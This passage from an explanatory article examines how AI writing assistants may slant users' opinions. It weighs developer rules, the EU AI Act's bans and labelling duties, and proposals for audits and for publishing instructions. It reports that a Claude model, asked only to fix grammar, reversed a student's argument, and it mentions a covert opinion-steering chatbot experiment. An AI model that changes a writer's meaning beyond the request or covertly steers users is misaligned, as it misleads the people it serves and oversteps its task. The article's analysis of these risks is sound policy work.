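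Reranking corrects how readers see the writer, which is a separate problem from changes in the writer's own beliefs. Autocomplete software could score each suggestion by which side it favors and keep the mix balanced over the whole session. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would prevent attitude shifts.

### Developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their models that are relevant to this influence. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, warns that because a model talks to so many people, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also gives the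 example of a user who wants an essay to flow better and probably doesn't want substantive changes to its content.

As written, these rules cover both slanted suggestions and edits that change a writer's meaning, but audits are needed to show how closely models follow them. Developers can use such documents in training, which should work better than an instruction added at the last moment, like the one that failed in Röttger and colleagues' study. But a slant can arise unintentionally, and a company that builds a product on a model adds its own instructions, as X did for its explanations of posts.

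### The law

The researchers who examined X's explanations think the law misses this kind of influence. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, EU laws such as the AI Act and the Digital Services Act cover dangers to democracy, harmful material and large-scale risks, but don't directly address small changes to the wording of posts. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, calls it a form of influence that "the law has yet to catch up with".

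The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban has applied since February 2025, but it covers only techniques that distort people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It is hard to call an accidental slant a manipulative technique, or a half-point shift in a survey about school tests significant harm. The ban would fit better if a company secretly tuned its assistant to help a political candidate.

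The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. It exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning, but whether an edit does either is often disputed. When researchers asked a Claude model to correct the grammar in a student's text about self-driving cars, it reversed the student's reason. A regulator who treated every grammar request as standard editing would exempt that edit. The mark would also not show in which direction an assistant had shifted the text.

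Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it as such, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't have this duty, so the teacher could post her views on the maths test without a label. Human review is also a weak safeguard against distortion, since most writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left the AI paragraph unchanged.

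There are good arguments against new rules, at least for now. Nobody seems to have shown that an ordinary assistant that hasn't been told to take sides changes its users' opinions, and the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment had little or no effect over eight weeks. A regulator who enforced balance would also have to decide what counts as a balanced suggestion about abortion or gun control, and a government with that power could use it to favour its own views.

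The objection about balance is weaker for rewriting, because an auditor can compare the result with the writer's own text. The auditor can check whether an assistant has shifted the opinion in a post about gun control without deciding who is right. Inline suggestions and drafts from short prompts are harder to audit, since there is no finished original to compare them with.

A lighter rule would require companies to publish their assistants' instructions and the results of audits for political slant. The researchers could trace the imbalance on X to a single guideline because X had published its instructions. Publication would reveal a slant that came from training only if the audits were good, and it would probably not help people while they write, since the warnings achieved so little. But journalists, researchers and rival companies could find the slant and press the company to correct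 it.
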